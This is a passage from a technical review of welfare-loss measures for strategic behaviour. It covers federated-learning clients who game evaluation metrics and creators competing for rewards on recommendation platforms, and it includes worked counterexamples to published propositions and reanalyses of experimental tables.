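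|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.095 | 1.3% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.344 | 0.375 | 8.3% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.480 | 17% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 25% | 25% |
| 1.2 | 0.300 | 0.480 | 38% | 40% |

Voting theorists have used both benchmarks. In *Sequential Elimination Voting Games*, Pavloff, Cazenave and Lang (2022) study elections in which voters take turns eliminating a candidate until one is left. They compute the price of anarchy and a "sincerity ratio", which divides welfare when everybody votes sincerely by welfare when everybody votes strategically. They added the second measure because, in the worst cases for the price of anarchy, the ideal candidate could not win even if all the voters were sincere, so it would be odd to blame strategic voting for that result. The same argument supports using honest play as the benchmark in federated learning, where clients may do too little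 work because the server pays too little, not because of gaming.

Welfare can be higher under strategic play than under honest play, however. In one of Pavloff and colleagues' examples, three voters choose among four candidates, and a candidate's welfare is the number of points it earns from its place in each voter's ranking. Sincere voting elects a candidate worth 7 points, and strategic voting elects one worth 6. If the voters vote in the opposite order, sincere voting yields 6 points and strategic voting 7. Treating sincere voting as aligned behaviour would then give a Price of Gaming of −1/6. Kim and colleagues state that their measure lies between 0 and 1 whenever the gaming equilibrium has non-negative welfare. This is guaranteed if the benchmark is the true optimum, but not if it is honest play.

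*Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021) uses a related measure from earlier research, which is a difference rather than a ratio. It is the voters' welfare under the candidate who wins when everyone votes truthfully, minus their welfare under the worst equilibrium winner they could reach by repeatedly changing their votes. In the worst case, this difference grows in proportion to the number of voters.

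An operator can use both benchmarks, because their ratios multiply to give the price of anarchy. At r = 0.1, optimal welfare is 5.26 times honest welfare, and honest welfare is 1.013 times welfare with gaming, so the price of anarchy is 5.33. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from weak pay. At r = 1, the two factors are 1 and 4/3, so all of the loss comes from gaming. The Price of Gaming against honest play is a sound measure of the welfare lost to gaming at a given pay rate, but it is misleading when used to choose that rate.

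To estimate the Price of Gaming, Kim and colleagues compare a population of honest clients with one in which a fixed share of clients game, so their estimates are closer to the honest-play version. Mixed populations have been studied before. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic tools for cryptocurrency security, describes the "price of malice", which measures how much worse a system of selfish players becomes when some players are malicious. Its baseline is selfish play, whereas Kim and colleagues use honest play. The researchers who introduced the price of malice also found that malicious players can improve the overall result, an effect they called the "fear factor". The price of malice, like the sincerity ratio, can therefore show a benefit from players one would expect to do harm.

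### The manipulability index

The Price of Gaming measures the welfare lost at an equilibrium. The manipulability index is supposed to measure how much room a policy leaves for gaming in the first place. At a given outcome, it is the largest value, over all clients and all the changes each could make alone, of

[ΔM]₊ / ([ΔW]₊ + ε),

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A policy's index is the largest value over a chosen set of outcomes, such as its equilibria.

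In the two-effort example, suppose a client can put at most 2 units into each kind of effort. At r = 1 and k = 0.5, the client settles on a = 1 and g = 0.5, for a metric of 1.25. Pushing both efforts to the maximum would raise the metric to 3 and lower welfare from 0.375 to −2. Since welfare does not rise, the denominator is ε and the index is 1.75/ε, which is 175 if ε = 0.01 and 1,750 if ε = 0.001. Whenever a gaming deviation exists, the size of the index depends mainly on a constant that the analyst picks. It also depends on the metric's units, so scoring clients out of 100 instead of out of 1 multiplies the index by 100.

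No client would make that change, because it would earn 3 at a cost of 4, for a payoff of −1, when it could have had 0.625. The index does not include payoffs, so it measures how far a client could move the metric, whether or not the client would want to.

*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures how tempting it is to lie under a voting rule by counting the extra copies of a truthful vote a voter would need to do at least as well as with their best lie. Under the Borda count, where voters give candidates points according to rank, the worst case is m − 2 copies for m candidates, however many people vote. Under instant-runoff voting, where the candidate with the fewest first choices drops out each round, it can be n − 1 copies for n voters, enough to make that voter's camp a majority.

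The same idea applies to the two-effort example. At a pay rate of r = 1, a client that can game earns 0.625. An honest client earns r²/2, so it would need a pay rate of about 1.12 to earn as much. The option of gaming is therefore worth a 12 per cent raise. Unlike the index, this number does not depend on ε or on the units of the metric.

Kim and colleagues' first proposition is that if the index is zero, every deviation that raises the metric also raises welfare. This is true, but only because no such deviation exists. The denominator is always positive, so the index can be zero only if the numerator is, which means no client can raise the metric. A server that gave every client 7 out of 10 regardless of their work would have an index of zero. A perfect metric, one always equal to welfare, would have a worse index than that constant score, because its index would be ΔW/(ΔW + ε), which is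 close to 1 wherever a client could still raise welfare a lot.

The same problem undermines a proposition about private tests. Kim and colleagues suggest mixing the public test, which clients can train for, with private tests whose scores clients can improve only by raising welfare. They state that shifting weight from public to private tests never raises the index. Their proof covers only deviations that leave welfare unchanged, for which the gain in the metric does shrink in proportion to the public test's weight. But the index also covers deviations that raise welfare. If the public score is always 7 out of 10 and the server shifts half the weight to a private test whose score equals welfare, the index rises from 0 to about 0.5 wherever a client could still raise welfare substantially, even though the new metric is plainly better.

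If the index is a finite number m, then ΔM is at most m([ΔW]₊ + ε) for every deviation, so a client that does not raise welfare can raise the metric by at most mε. In the two-effort example, this limit is 175 × 0.01 = 1.75. An operator could drop ε and directly report the largest metric gain from any change that does not raise welfare. That gain would be zero exactly when there are no gaming deviations, as with a perfect metric.

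### From the index to the Price of Gaming

The most important proposition connects the index to the Price of Gaming. It compares two policies for the same clients, with similar aligned benchmarks. Kim and colleagues state that if the new policy has a lower index than the old one, its worst-case Price of Gaming is no higher, apart from a correction Δ. They describe Δ as the effect of which equilibrium the clients reach, and state that it vanishes when equilibria change smoothly. If this were right, an operator could reduce the harm from gaming by lowering the index alone.

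The proof, in an appendix to the version that Kim and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, first derives a ceiling for each policy:

worst-case Price of Gaming ≤ c × index,

where c depends on how strongly welfare and the equilibrium respond to changes in strategy. A lower index then gives the new policy a lower ceiling, provided that c stays the same. But the last step treats the old policy's ceiling as if it were its actual Price of Gaming. If the old policy had a ceiling of 40 per cent and an actual loss of 5 per cent, and the new one had a ceiling of 20 per cent and an actual loss of 15 per cent, both inequalities would hold and the new policy would still be worse.

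This can happen in the two-effort example with r = 1 and k = 0.5 unchanged and at most 2 units of each effort. Two policies use the same metric and the same pay, and both have an aligned benchmark of 0.5. One has no audits, while the other has audits and an expected fine of 0.5 per unit of gaming.

| | No audits | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming effort at equilibrium | 0.5 | 0 |
| Price of Gaming | 25% | 0% |
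| Index, measured at the aligned benchmark | 2/ε | 2/ε |
| Index, measured at equilibrium | 1.75/ε | 2/ε |

The fine cancels the gain from each unit of gaming, so the audited client does not game. The proof measures the index at the aligned benchmark, where it is the same with and without audits. The proposition then implies that the two policies' Prices of Gaming are equal apart from Δ, but the Price of Gaming is 25 per cent without audits and zero with them. If we measure the index at equilibrium, as the definition allows, the policy without audits has the higher Price of Gaming but the lower index, because its client is already gaming and has less room to raise the metric by gaming more.

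The choice of equilibrium cannot explain the gap either, because each policy has only one equilibrium, which moves smoothly as the fine changes. The appendix calculates Δ from the difference between the two policies' values of c. If both use the smallest c that works for the unaudited policy, the ceiling is 25 per cent for each and Δ is zero, so the proposition is false. If the audited policy uses its own smaller c, Δ can reach 25 points, and the inequality then holds but has no practical use for an operator.

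Fines work by changing what clients gain from gaming, but the index leaves those gains out. Kim and colleagues caution that a high index shows only a capacity for gaming, which clients may not use. The ceiling still provides a one-sided guarantee, because an operator who knew c could rule out large losses when the index was small enough. But c depends on clients' costs and on how they would respond to a rule change, which a server usually can't observe.

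### Cooperation and sanctions

Clients can also act together, for better or worse. Hospitals might share information about how to calibrate their models, which could help patients, or they might coordinate their updates to push up each other's scores. The Price of Cooperation measures the effect of a joint change by a group of clients:

Price of Cooperation = (W(after) − W(before)) / |W(before)|.

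Kim and colleagues call cooperation benign if the result is positive and harmful if it is negative, so a high "price" is good here. In the earlier two-task example, the clients could get stuck at a welfare of 1 because neither could improve the outcome alone. If they agree that client 1 does B and client 2 does A, welfare rises to 2 and the Price of Cooperation is 100 per cent.

The Price of Gaming and the Price of Cooperation are each a change in welfare divided by the welfare before that change, so a loss and an equal gain give different percentages. When gaming lowers welfare from 0.5 to 0.375, the Price of Gaming is 25 per cent. If clients then agree to stop gaming and welfare returns to 0.5, the Price of Cooperation is 33 per cent.

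Sanctions meant to stop gaming may also discourage benign cooperation. Kim and colleagues model a client's payoff as V − αD, where V is what an action earns before penalties, D is its exposure to detection, and α is the strength of the sanctions. They define α_min as the lowest strength at which harmful gaming is no longer any client's best choice, and α_benign as the highest strength at which some form of benign cooperation is still worthwhile. They claim that α_min never exceeds α_benign, which would mean the operator can always set sanctions that stop harmful gaming without stopping all benign cooperation.

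Suppose that, compared with ordinary honest work, gaming gains a client 10 and benign cooperation gains it 1, and that each adds 1 to the client's exposure to detection. Cooperation could easily add exposure if two hospitals that share calibration data send in similar updates, since an auditor looking for collusion might flag the similarity. Gaming stops being worthwhile when α reaches 10, and cooperation when α reaches 1, so α_min is 10 and α_benign is 1, the reverse of the claimed order. At α = 5, a client still gains 5 by gaming but would lose 4 by cooperating, so the operator has stopped the cooperation but not the gaming.

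The appendix adds the condition that benign cooperation must not be penalised more heavily than harmful gaming. The example meets this condition because the penalties are equal, but the thresholds are still in the wrong order. Their order depends on each action's gain divided by its exposure. The thresholds fall in the claimed order only if the ratio of gaming's exposure to cooperation's is at least as large as the ratio of their gains, which is ten here. If better audits cut the exposure of cooperation from 1 to 0.05, α_benign rises to 20, and any α between 10 and 20 deters gaming and leaves this cooperation worthwhile.

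Auditing everybody more often doesn't correct the order of the thresholds. Doubling both exposures, for example, only lowers them to 5 and 0.5. The operator needs audits that can tell gaming from cooperation. Even then, α_benign applies only to the form of cooperation that best withstands sanctions, and other forms may stop being worthwhile well below it. If some profitable form of gaming leaves no auditable trace, its exposure is zero and no level of sanctions deters it, so α_min is not always finite, contrary to the proposition. The thresholds are still correct for any particular actions whose gains and exposures the operator knows.

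Kim and colleagues also propose a method for choosing which clients to audit on a limited budget. It adds clients one at a time, each time picking the one whose audit would reduce gaming most. If audits have diminishing returns, a standard theorem guarantees that this method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible reduction.

Collusion can violate the assumption of diminishing returns. Suppose an auditor can detect two colluding clients only by comparing their updates, so that auditing both is worth 10 and auditing either alone is worth nothing. Two other clients are worth 1 each. With a budget of two audits, the one-at-a-time method picks the other two clients and achieves 2 out of 10. Kim and colleagues recommend tests that compare clients in pairs or groups to detect this kind of collusion, so an operator who follows that advice can't rely on the 63 per cent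 guarantee.

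## What the federated-learning experiments measured

Kim and colleagues estimated the Price of Gaming in a simulator and in real training runs, each time by comparison with a run in which every client was honest. In most of the runs with gaming, 30 per cent of clients gamed. The results show how much damage that mix does, but they can't show whether clients who were free to choose would end up in it.

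### The simulator

Every simulated client is permanently either honest or gaming. It takes part in a round if it expects to gain enough. Honest clients train on all their data, while gaming clients concentrate on the data that counts most in the public test and neglect the rest. Welfare and the metric are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the figures are averages after the system has settled.

| | All clients honest | 30% of clients game |
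|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.952 | 0.325 |
| Metric | 0.952 | 0.358 |
| Share of clients taking part | 0.952 | 0.638 |

The Price of Gaming is 0.658, a loss of about two thirds. The metric fell by 62 per cent and participation by a third, so an operator who had seen the honest system run would notice the drop. The metric overstates welfare by only 0.033, while welfare has fallen by 0.627. Kim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the metric and participation still look healthy, so the harm is hard to diagnose from the metric alone.

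Some of the welfare loss may come from clients leaving rather than from what the gaming clients do. When everyone is honest, welfare equals participation to three decimal places, which suggests that the simulator ties the two closely. If welfare had fallen only as much as participation did, it would have dropped to 0.638, and that drop would be half of the total loss.

Raising the sanctions from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the price only slightly, from 0.668 to 0.643. No penalty in this simulator can turn a gaming client honest. It can only keep the client away, and participation hardly changed (from 0.637 to 0.632). The experiment therefore can't locate α_min, the strength at which gaming stops being worthwhile, although Kim and colleagues read the lower price as progress towards it.

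The experiments also varied how the score was weighted between the public test and private tests. Cutting the public weight from 1.0 to 0.2 narrowed the gap between metric and welfare from 0.058 to 0.011. This seems to reflect the change in weighting more than better behaviour. If the private score tracks welfare, the gap equals the public weight times the amount by which the public score exceeds welfare. Dividing each reported gap by its weight gives between 0.052 and 0.058 at all five settings, so the public score stayed about as inflated as before.

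Welfare fell from 0.341 to 0.309 and participation from 0.673 to 0.603, so the price rose from 0.642 to 0.675. Kim and colleagues suggest that all clients, including honest ones, saw less reward for contributing. An operator who judged by the gap would have picked the worst of the five settings.

The result is also hard to reconcile with their propositions on private tests and the manipulability index, which together suggest that the price should not have risen. They don't report the index for any of the experiments, so we can't tell from the data which proposition failed.

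### Clothing images and the choice of welfare

For a test with a real model, Kim and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of clothing in ten classes. They divided the training images among 30 clients and trained for 40 rounds. The metric was accuracy on public images of five classes, and they defined welfare as accuracy on the other five. In the gaming run, nine clients dropped or heavily down-weighted their images of the welfare classes.

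| Accuracy on | All clients honest | 9 of 30 clients game |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded classes (the metric) | 0.868 | 0.972 |
| Welfare classes | 0.898 | 0.862 |
| All ten classes | 0.877 | 0.888 |

The price is 4 per cent, far below the 66 per cent in the simulator, but this time an operator would see nothing wrong because the metric and overall accuracy both improved. Kim and colleagues report the same pattern with 20 and 40 per cent of clients gaming and with other choices of classes, but they give no figures for these cases.

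If overall accuracy were the measure of welfare, the price would be (0.877 − 0.888)/0.877, or −1.3 per cent. The nine clients would have raised both the metric and welfare, so by the definition they wouldn't have been gaming.

Gaming would lower weighted accuracy in these runs only if the welfare classes carried more than about 62 per cent of the weight. The Fashion-MNIST test set has equally many images of each class, so overall accuracy should be the average of the accuracies on the rewarded and welfare classes. That puts accuracy on test images of the rewarded classes at about 0.856 in the honest run and 0.914 in the gaming run, a gain of 5.8 points, compared with a loss of 3.6 points on the welfare classes. The metric rose by 10.4 points, so only a little over half of the apparent gain carried over to the test images.

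Kim and colleagues mention the worst-off group's performance as another possible measure of welfare. The weaker group scored about 0.856 before and 0.862 after, so by that measure almost nothing changed. The price of 4 per cent is the right figure for an operator who cares only about the five unrewarded classes, perhaps because mistakes there are dangerous, but it is of little use to an operator who cares about all ten.

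### Audits, noise and a better-aligned score

An operator may be able to measure welfare at only some clients. To test how well a partial audit would work, Kim and colleagues set up six patterns of gaming, computed the price of each from all clients, and then estimated it repeatedly from random samples of clients.

| Share of clients audited | Rank correlation with the true prices | Typical spread of the estimate |
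|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.771 | 2.2 points |
| 25% | 0.943 | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 0.771 | 0.6 points |

Auditing half the clients ranked the patterns less accurately than auditing a quarter, with a correlation of 0.771 compared with 0.943, but near-ties could easily account for the difference. With only six patterns, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers a perfect correlation to 0.943, and swapping two patterns that are two places apart lowers it to 0.771. The spread is more informative. It shrinks steadily as coverage rises, and at 10 per cent coverage it is large compared with the 5 per cent price used as the alarm threshold. At each level of coverage, one of the six patterns set off the alarm wrongly, and the alarm missed none that should have set it off. The auditor in this test also knows what welfare would be if everyone were honest, which an operator would have to estimate.

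Another test added random noise to clients' updates, as a system might do to protect privacy. The last column below compares gaming and honest clients at the same noise level.

| Noise level | Welfare, honest | Welfare, 30% gaming | Published price | Price at equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.883 | 0.829 | 5.45% | 6.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.880 | 0.829 | 5.44% | 5.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.844 | 0.781 | 10.95% | 7.5% |

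Kim and colleagues state that the published prices use the welfare of honest clients without noise, 0.883, as their reference. But all three prices match a reference near 0.877. A reference of 0.883 would give prices of 6.1, 6.1 and 11.6 per cent.

This discrepancy matters less than the use of a fixed reference, which attributes damage from noise to gaming. The published price doubles at the highest noise level, largely because noise makes the honest system worse too. When the gamed and honest systems are compared at the same noise level, the price rises only from 6.1 to 7.5 per cent. Noise may still increase the harm from gaming, but the effect is much smaller than in the published column.

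In a third test, they mixed accuracy on the welfare classes into the metric. As the weight on that accuracy rose from 0 to 0.6, the price fell from 5.9 to 3.3 per cent, which they attribute to weaker incentives to game. But half of the reduction in damage came from a fall in the honest runs' welfare, from 0.892 to 0.880. Honest clients train in the same way whatever the metric, so this fall is probably chance variation between runs, and it is large compared with the effect under study. At a weight of 0.6, the supposedly gaming clients also lowered the metric slightly, from 0.8755 to 0.8740, so a client rewarded by that metric would have had little reason to copy them.

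### A negative price

Kim and colleagues used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with accuracy on digits as the metric and accuracy on letters as welfare. They tested two attacks that corrupt the shared model, each against two defences, one that filters out unusual updates and one that gives suspicious updates less weight. Of the 32 clients, 30 per cent were malicious.

| Defence | Attack | Metric | Welfare | Price |
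|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | None | 0.753 | 0.509 | – |
| Filtering | A | 0.661 | 0.325 | 0.362 |
| Filtering | B | 0.690 | 0.431 | 0.153 |
| Reweighting | None | 0.639 | 0.382 | – |
| Reweighting | A | 0.789 | 0.502 | −0.315 |
| Reweighting | B | 0.696 | 0.420 | −0.099 |

A price of −0.315 literally means that attack A raised welfare by almost a third, but Kim and colleagues warn against concluding that gaming is beneficial. They take a negative price as a sign that the baseline was poor, and name three possible reasons: defences that suppress honest updates, the way audits are targeted, and changes in who takes part. In this experiment the server drew clients at random and the design included no audits, so only the first reason seems to apply. It is plausible because reweighting does much worse than filtering when nobody attacks, but it doesn't explain why malicious clients would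 make the defence suppress fewer honest updates.

Measuring welfare against a common benchmark, the experiment's best value of 0.509, separates the two effects. With reweighting, welfare is 25 per cent below that benchmark when there is no attack and 1.3 per cent below it under attack A. An operator would learn from this that the defence needs fixing, which the figure of −0.315 obscures.

None of the four attacks fits the definition of gaming, because each moved the metric and welfare in the same direction. Both attacks under filtering lowered them, which is sabotage, and both attacks under reweighting raised them.

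### What an equilibrium experiment would need

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their clients follow fixed strategies. The two-effort example, with a pay rate of 1 and k = 0.5, shows how fixed strategies affect the measured loss. Each honest client produces welfare of 0.5 and each gaming client 0.375. If an experimenter makes 30 per cent of clients game, average welfare is 0.4625, a loss of 7.5 per cent. But at equilibrium without audits, every client games and the loss is 25 per cent, while with an expected fine of 0.5, no client games and the loss is zero. An experimenter who held the mix and the behaviour fixed would measure 7.5 per cent in both cases.

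An equilibrium experiment needs a reward rule, the clients' costs, and clients who can choose, but it need not be very large. In the Fashion-MNIST run, clients hold broadly similar data, so an experimenter could treat them as interchangeable and train one model for each number of gaming clients from 0 to 30. These 31 training runs would show what an honest client and a gaming client earn in each case. A number is an equilibrium if no gaming client would earn more by turning honest and no honest client would earn more by gaming. The equilibrium with the lowest welfare then gives the worst-case price.

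The price could be far from 4 per cent. If all 30 clients gained by dropping the welfare classes, nobody would train on those classes, accuracy on them would be close to zero, and the price would approach 100 per cent. If audits ensured that no client gained by gaming, the price would be zero.

Other researchers have trained models with clients who respond to incentives, but these clients choose how much to contribute, not whether to game the metric. Liu, Wang and Zuazua (2024), in *Nonlinear Equilibrium Transitions in a Potential Game Model for Federated Learning*, compute how much effort self-interested clients would settle on and then train models with those effort levels. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026), clients adjust their contributions during training. In one experiment with five clients and several possible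 equilibria, three clients ended up contributing their maximum and two contributed nothing. The method steers clients to the equilibrium with the highest welfare, so it is relevant to the price of stability but does not establish the price of anarchy.

Letting clients choose how much data to contribute can also reveal losses that involve no gaming. In *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026) study paying each client its Shapley value, its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which clients could have joined. They prove that if every client contributes some but not all of its data at equilibrium, welfare is below its maximum because at least one client contributes too much. Suppose one client's data is worth 1, two clients' data is worth 1.4 together, and supplying data costs each client 0.5. Welfare is highest, at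 0.5, if only one client contributes. But two contributors would receive 0.7 each, so both contribute and welfare falls to 0.4. Comparing honest clients with gaming clients would miss this loss, because both clients are honest.

### Clients who choose whom to train with

Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, proved the first constant bound on the price of anarchy for a model of federated learning. In their model, each client chooses whom to train with and wants to estimate an average for its own population, such as the typical outcome for a hospital's patients. Pooling data reduces random error, but it also shifts the estimate towards other clients' populations, especially those with a lot of data. The model includes no metric or payment for clients to game.

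An arrangement is stable here if no client wants to move to a group whose members would all accept it. In the example, clients A, B and C have 1, 8 and 15 samples.

| Who trains together | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C | Total, weighted by samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B; C alone | 2.691 | 1.136 | 0.667 | 21.778 |
| A and C; B alone | 2.382 | 1.250 | 0.633 | 21.875 |
| All three | 1.834 | 1.253 | 0.670 | 21.917 |

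Pairing A with B gives the lowest total error, but A does better with C, and C gains from joining A. B then prefers to stay alone. The only stable arrangement is therefore A with C and B alone, so the price of anarchy is 21.875/21.778, or 1.0045.

Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the ratio never exceeds 9. Let μ be the average noise in a sample and σ² the variation between clients' true averages. A client with n samples gets an error of μ/n on its own, so its error in a stable arrangement is never higher than that. A client with many samples can't get its error below half of μ/n in any group, which limits its ratio to 2. One with fewer samples can't get its error below σ², so its ratio is at most μ/(nσ²), which is 9 or less as long as n is at least μ/(9σ²). The proof handles smaller clients separately, by showing that either they have partners with enough data to keep their error down, or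 they are stable only if they all train together.

If every client has at least μ/σ² samples, every stable arrangement is optimal, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1. The two standard arrangements, everyone training alone and everyone training together, can each be worse than the optimum by any factor. In this model, an operator who imposes one of them without checking can do more harm than clients left to choose their own partners.

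The limit of 9 applies to errors, so it isn't directly comparable with prices based on accuracy. In the Fashion-MNIST run, accuracy on the welfare classes fell by a factor of 1.04, but the error rate rose from 10.2 to 13.8 per cent, a factor of 1.35.

*Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2026) comes closest to the kind of experiment that the Price of Gaming lacks. Hasan divided images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, among four clients and trained a model for each of the 15 groups they could form. This was done 25 times in each of five versions of the problem, for a total of 1,875 training runs. The runs gave a value for every group, so Hasan could check all 15 ways of dividing up the clients and find the stable ones.

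Clients received pay that depended on which others were in their group. In the main setting, each of the five versions had only one stable arrangement, which was optimal, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability were both 1. But in three of the versions, the optimum was for everyone to train alone, so there was little cooperation to lose. When accuracy was worth a fifth as much, two versions dropped out because one client could not cover its own costs. In the other three, the price of stability was 1.291, 1.225 and 1.038, so even the best stable arrangement lost up to 22.5 per cent of the possible welfare. These figures are less certain, because resampling the data often changed which arrangement was optimal.

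The rule for dividing a group's surplus affected whether an equilibrium existed. When groups split their surplus equally, three of the five versions had no equilibrium, and clients kept moving in cycles.

Experiments like this stay small because the number of groups doubles with each extra client. Thirty clients could form more than a billion groups. Each run here took roughly 19 seconds, so training every group once, one after another, would take about 600 years.

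Hasan also proves that keeping pay within budget does not limit the loss of welfare. Suppose two clients are worth 1/2 each alone and 100 together, but the pay rule leaves each of them worse off by 1 if they team up. They stay apart, so welfare is 1 instead of a possible 100. The rule respects the upper limit on pay in Vetta's valid utility games but violates the lower limit, because neither client receives any of the value it would add by joining the other.

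## Welfare ratios when content creators compete for rewards

The most exact results on how a reward rule changes the welfare ratio come from models of recommendation platforms. In these models, creators choose what to make based on the rewards, and several models published since 2023 derive how much users lose as a result. The loss depends mainly on whether creators earn more by serving users who have little to watch, and on whether the metric also rises with things users dislike.

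### The top-K game

In the 2023 model of Yao and colleagues, each user sees the K most relevant items, with relevance scored from 0 to 1. The user's utility from an item is its relevance plus a random amount that the platform can't predict, perhaps because it depends on the user's mood. The user picks the item with the highest total. The random amounts average zero, and a noise level, written τ here, determines their typical size. If the K items have relevance σ₁ to σ_K, the user's expected utility is

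τ · log(exp(σ₁/τ) + ... + exp(σ_K/τ)).

In the main version, creators earn engagement, the total utility of the users who pick their items, so total pay equals welfare. Yao and colleagues prove that welfare has diminishing returns and that each creator earns at least c times their marginal contribution, where c is 1 or more. A creator can earn more than they add because some of their viewers would have been almost as happy with another item. By the same steps as in valid utility games, the price of anarchy is below 1 + 1/c, where

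c = (B + 1) · log(B + K) / ((B + K) · log(1 + B/K)) and B = e^(1/τ) − 1.

| Noise level τ | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.84 | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.30 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.38 | 1.21 | 1.14 |

The upper bound on the price of anarchy is 2 when the platform shows one item or when users' choices involve almost no randomness. The bound falls as the number of items shown (K) or the randomness in users' choices (τ) rises. The proof uses a smoothness argument, so the bound also covers creators who learn by trial and error.

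Part of the improvement comes from users having more items to choose from, regardless of what creators make. At τ = 1, a user who sees 100 irrelevant items still gets log 100, or about 4.6, by picking whichever one happens to appeal. If all 100 were perfectly relevant, the user would get only 1 more. The ratio therefore can't exceed 5.6/4.6, or 1.22, even if every creator made the worst content they could, and the proved limit of 1.14 is only slightly lower. At τ = 0.1, choosing among 100 irrelevant items is worth only 0.46, so the limit of 1.54 does depend on creators' incentives. An operator who lengthens the list should expect users to be more likely to find something that happens to appeal, but this doesn't mean creators will choose better topics.

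Yao and colleagues also construct games with high ratios to test how tight the limit is. At τ = 0.1 and K = 5, their construction gives a ratio above 1.55 when there are enough creators, against a limit of 1.84. The construction works only if τ log K is at most 1/5, which at τ = 0.1 means seven items or fewer, so it doesn't show whether any game reaches the lower limits in the table. In simulated games with τ = 0.1, five creators, and half of all users in one interest group, the worst ratio in ten random draws was 1.72 at K = 1 and 1.42 at K = 5.

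They also infer that no other way of choosing K items could do much better than showing the most relevant ones. This is true where the limit is close to 1, but at τ = 0.1 and K = 5 the limit allows another policy to gain up to 46 per cent of optimal welfare.

### Paying for views or for satisfaction

The limit of 2 does not hold if the creators' reward is exposure, meaning the number of users who pick their items. Suppose the platform shows each user one item and choices involve no randomness. The users are 100 casual users, who each get a utility of 0.01 from any general video, and 40 enthusiasts, who each get 1 from a specialist video and nothing from a general one. Creator A can make either kind of video, and creator B can make only general ones.

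If A makes a general video, A and B share the casual users, so A gets at least 50 views. A specialist video would get 40. When the platform pays for exposure, A therefore makes a general video, and welfare is 1 instead of the possible 41. When the platform pays for engagement, A makes a specialist video, because it earns 40 and a general one earns about 0.5. Yao and colleagues prove that the exposure ratio has no upper limit when K = 1 by lowering the casual users' 0.01 toward zero.

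In simulations, creators could make either niche content or a safe item that gave everyone a little satisfaction. With more than ten creators, the welfare ratio sometimes exceeded 2 when creators were paid for exposure. Paying them for engagement did better throughout, especially when the safe item was poor.

This result supports rewarding creators for engagement only where engagement measures how much users benefit from an item. In the model, engagement and user benefit are identical, so no creator can raise engagement without benefiting users. Yao and colleagues leave open what happens when the two are correlated but not identical.

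### Why creators crowd onto popular topics

Paying for engagement can still leave small audiences unserved. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems*, prove this for a broad class of reward rules, which they call merit-based monotone mechanisms. For each user, such a rule turns the relevance scores of all the items into payments to their creators. It is merit-based if it meets these conditions:

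- An irrelevant item earns nothing, and a perfectly relevant item with no relevant competitors earns something.
- A more relevant item earns at least as much as a less relevant one.
- No creator's reward rises because a competitor's item becomes more relevant.

A reward rule is monotone if the total paid to all creators never falls when one of them makes a more relevant item. Exposure pay and engagement pay are both monotone.

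The theorem concerns a family of games with n creators and 2n users. One popular topic attracts n + 1 users, and each of the other n − 1 users wants a different niche topic. Every creator can cover any one topic at no cost. Users give some attention to each of the top K items, and their utility is the relevance of those items weighted by that attention.

Under any merit-based monotone rule, the only equilibrium is for every creator to cover the popular topic. Each creator then gets 1/n of the rewards from n + 1 users, slightly more than one user's worth. A creator who left for a niche would collect the whole reward from one user, but because the rule is monotone, that reward is no larger than the total generated by a user with many good items. Leaving therefore lowers a creator's reward, and for the same reason a creator who starts in a niche gains by switching to the popular topic.

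Suppose that users give equal attention to all K items. When every creator chooses the popular topic, welfare is K(n + 1). Only K creators are needed to fill those users' lists, so the other n − K could each have served a niche user without reducing anyone else's welfare. The optimum is therefore K(n + 1) + n − K. As n grows, the equilibrium's share of optimal welfare falls towards K/(K + 1), which is a half at K = 1 and five sixths at K = 5, giving prices of anarchy of 2 and 1.2.

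The share of welfare kept is highest when users give every item in the list equal attention. If S is a user's total attention to the list divided by their attention to the top item, this share approaches S/(S + 1). Yao and colleagues simulate a list of five items with attention declining down the list, so S is about 2.95. The share kept is then about 75 per cent, compared with 83 per cent under equal attention.

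A small instance has four creators, five sports fans and three other users, who want travel, chess and cooking respectively. The platform shows each user one item and pays its creator 1 per view. In the table, creators who don't cover sport each cover a different niche. The last two columns show what each creator would earn if the platform paid them their marginal contribution.

| Creators covering sport | Welfare | Pay per view: sport | Pay per view: niche | Marginal contribution: sport | Marginal contribution: niche |
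|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | – | 0 | – |
| 3 | 6 | 1.67 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 5.00 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Under pay per view, a niche creator always gains by switching to sport, because even the fourth sports creator earns 1.25. All four end up in sport, and the price of anarchy is 8/5, or 1.6. Since this is the only equilibrium, the price of stability is also 1.6. Showing creators a better arrangement would not help, because they would not stay in it.

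The welfare loss depends heavily on the size of the popular audience. With three sports fans, four sports creators would earn 0.75 each, so one would leave for a niche. With 50 fans, all four would stay, but the niches would be a smaller share of the audience and the ratio would be only 53/50, or 1.06. The theorem uses an audience just large enough to keep every creator, which is where the loss is greatest. It proves that every rule in the class does badly in some case, but doesn't show how much a particular platform is losing.

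### Paying less where good content is plentiful

Yao and colleagues keep the merit conditions and drop monotonicity. Under their alternative, backward rewarding mechanisms, a creator's reward from a user depends on the creator's own relevance and on the items ranked below it. If r₁ to r_n are the weights for each position in the ranking, the creator ranked i earns

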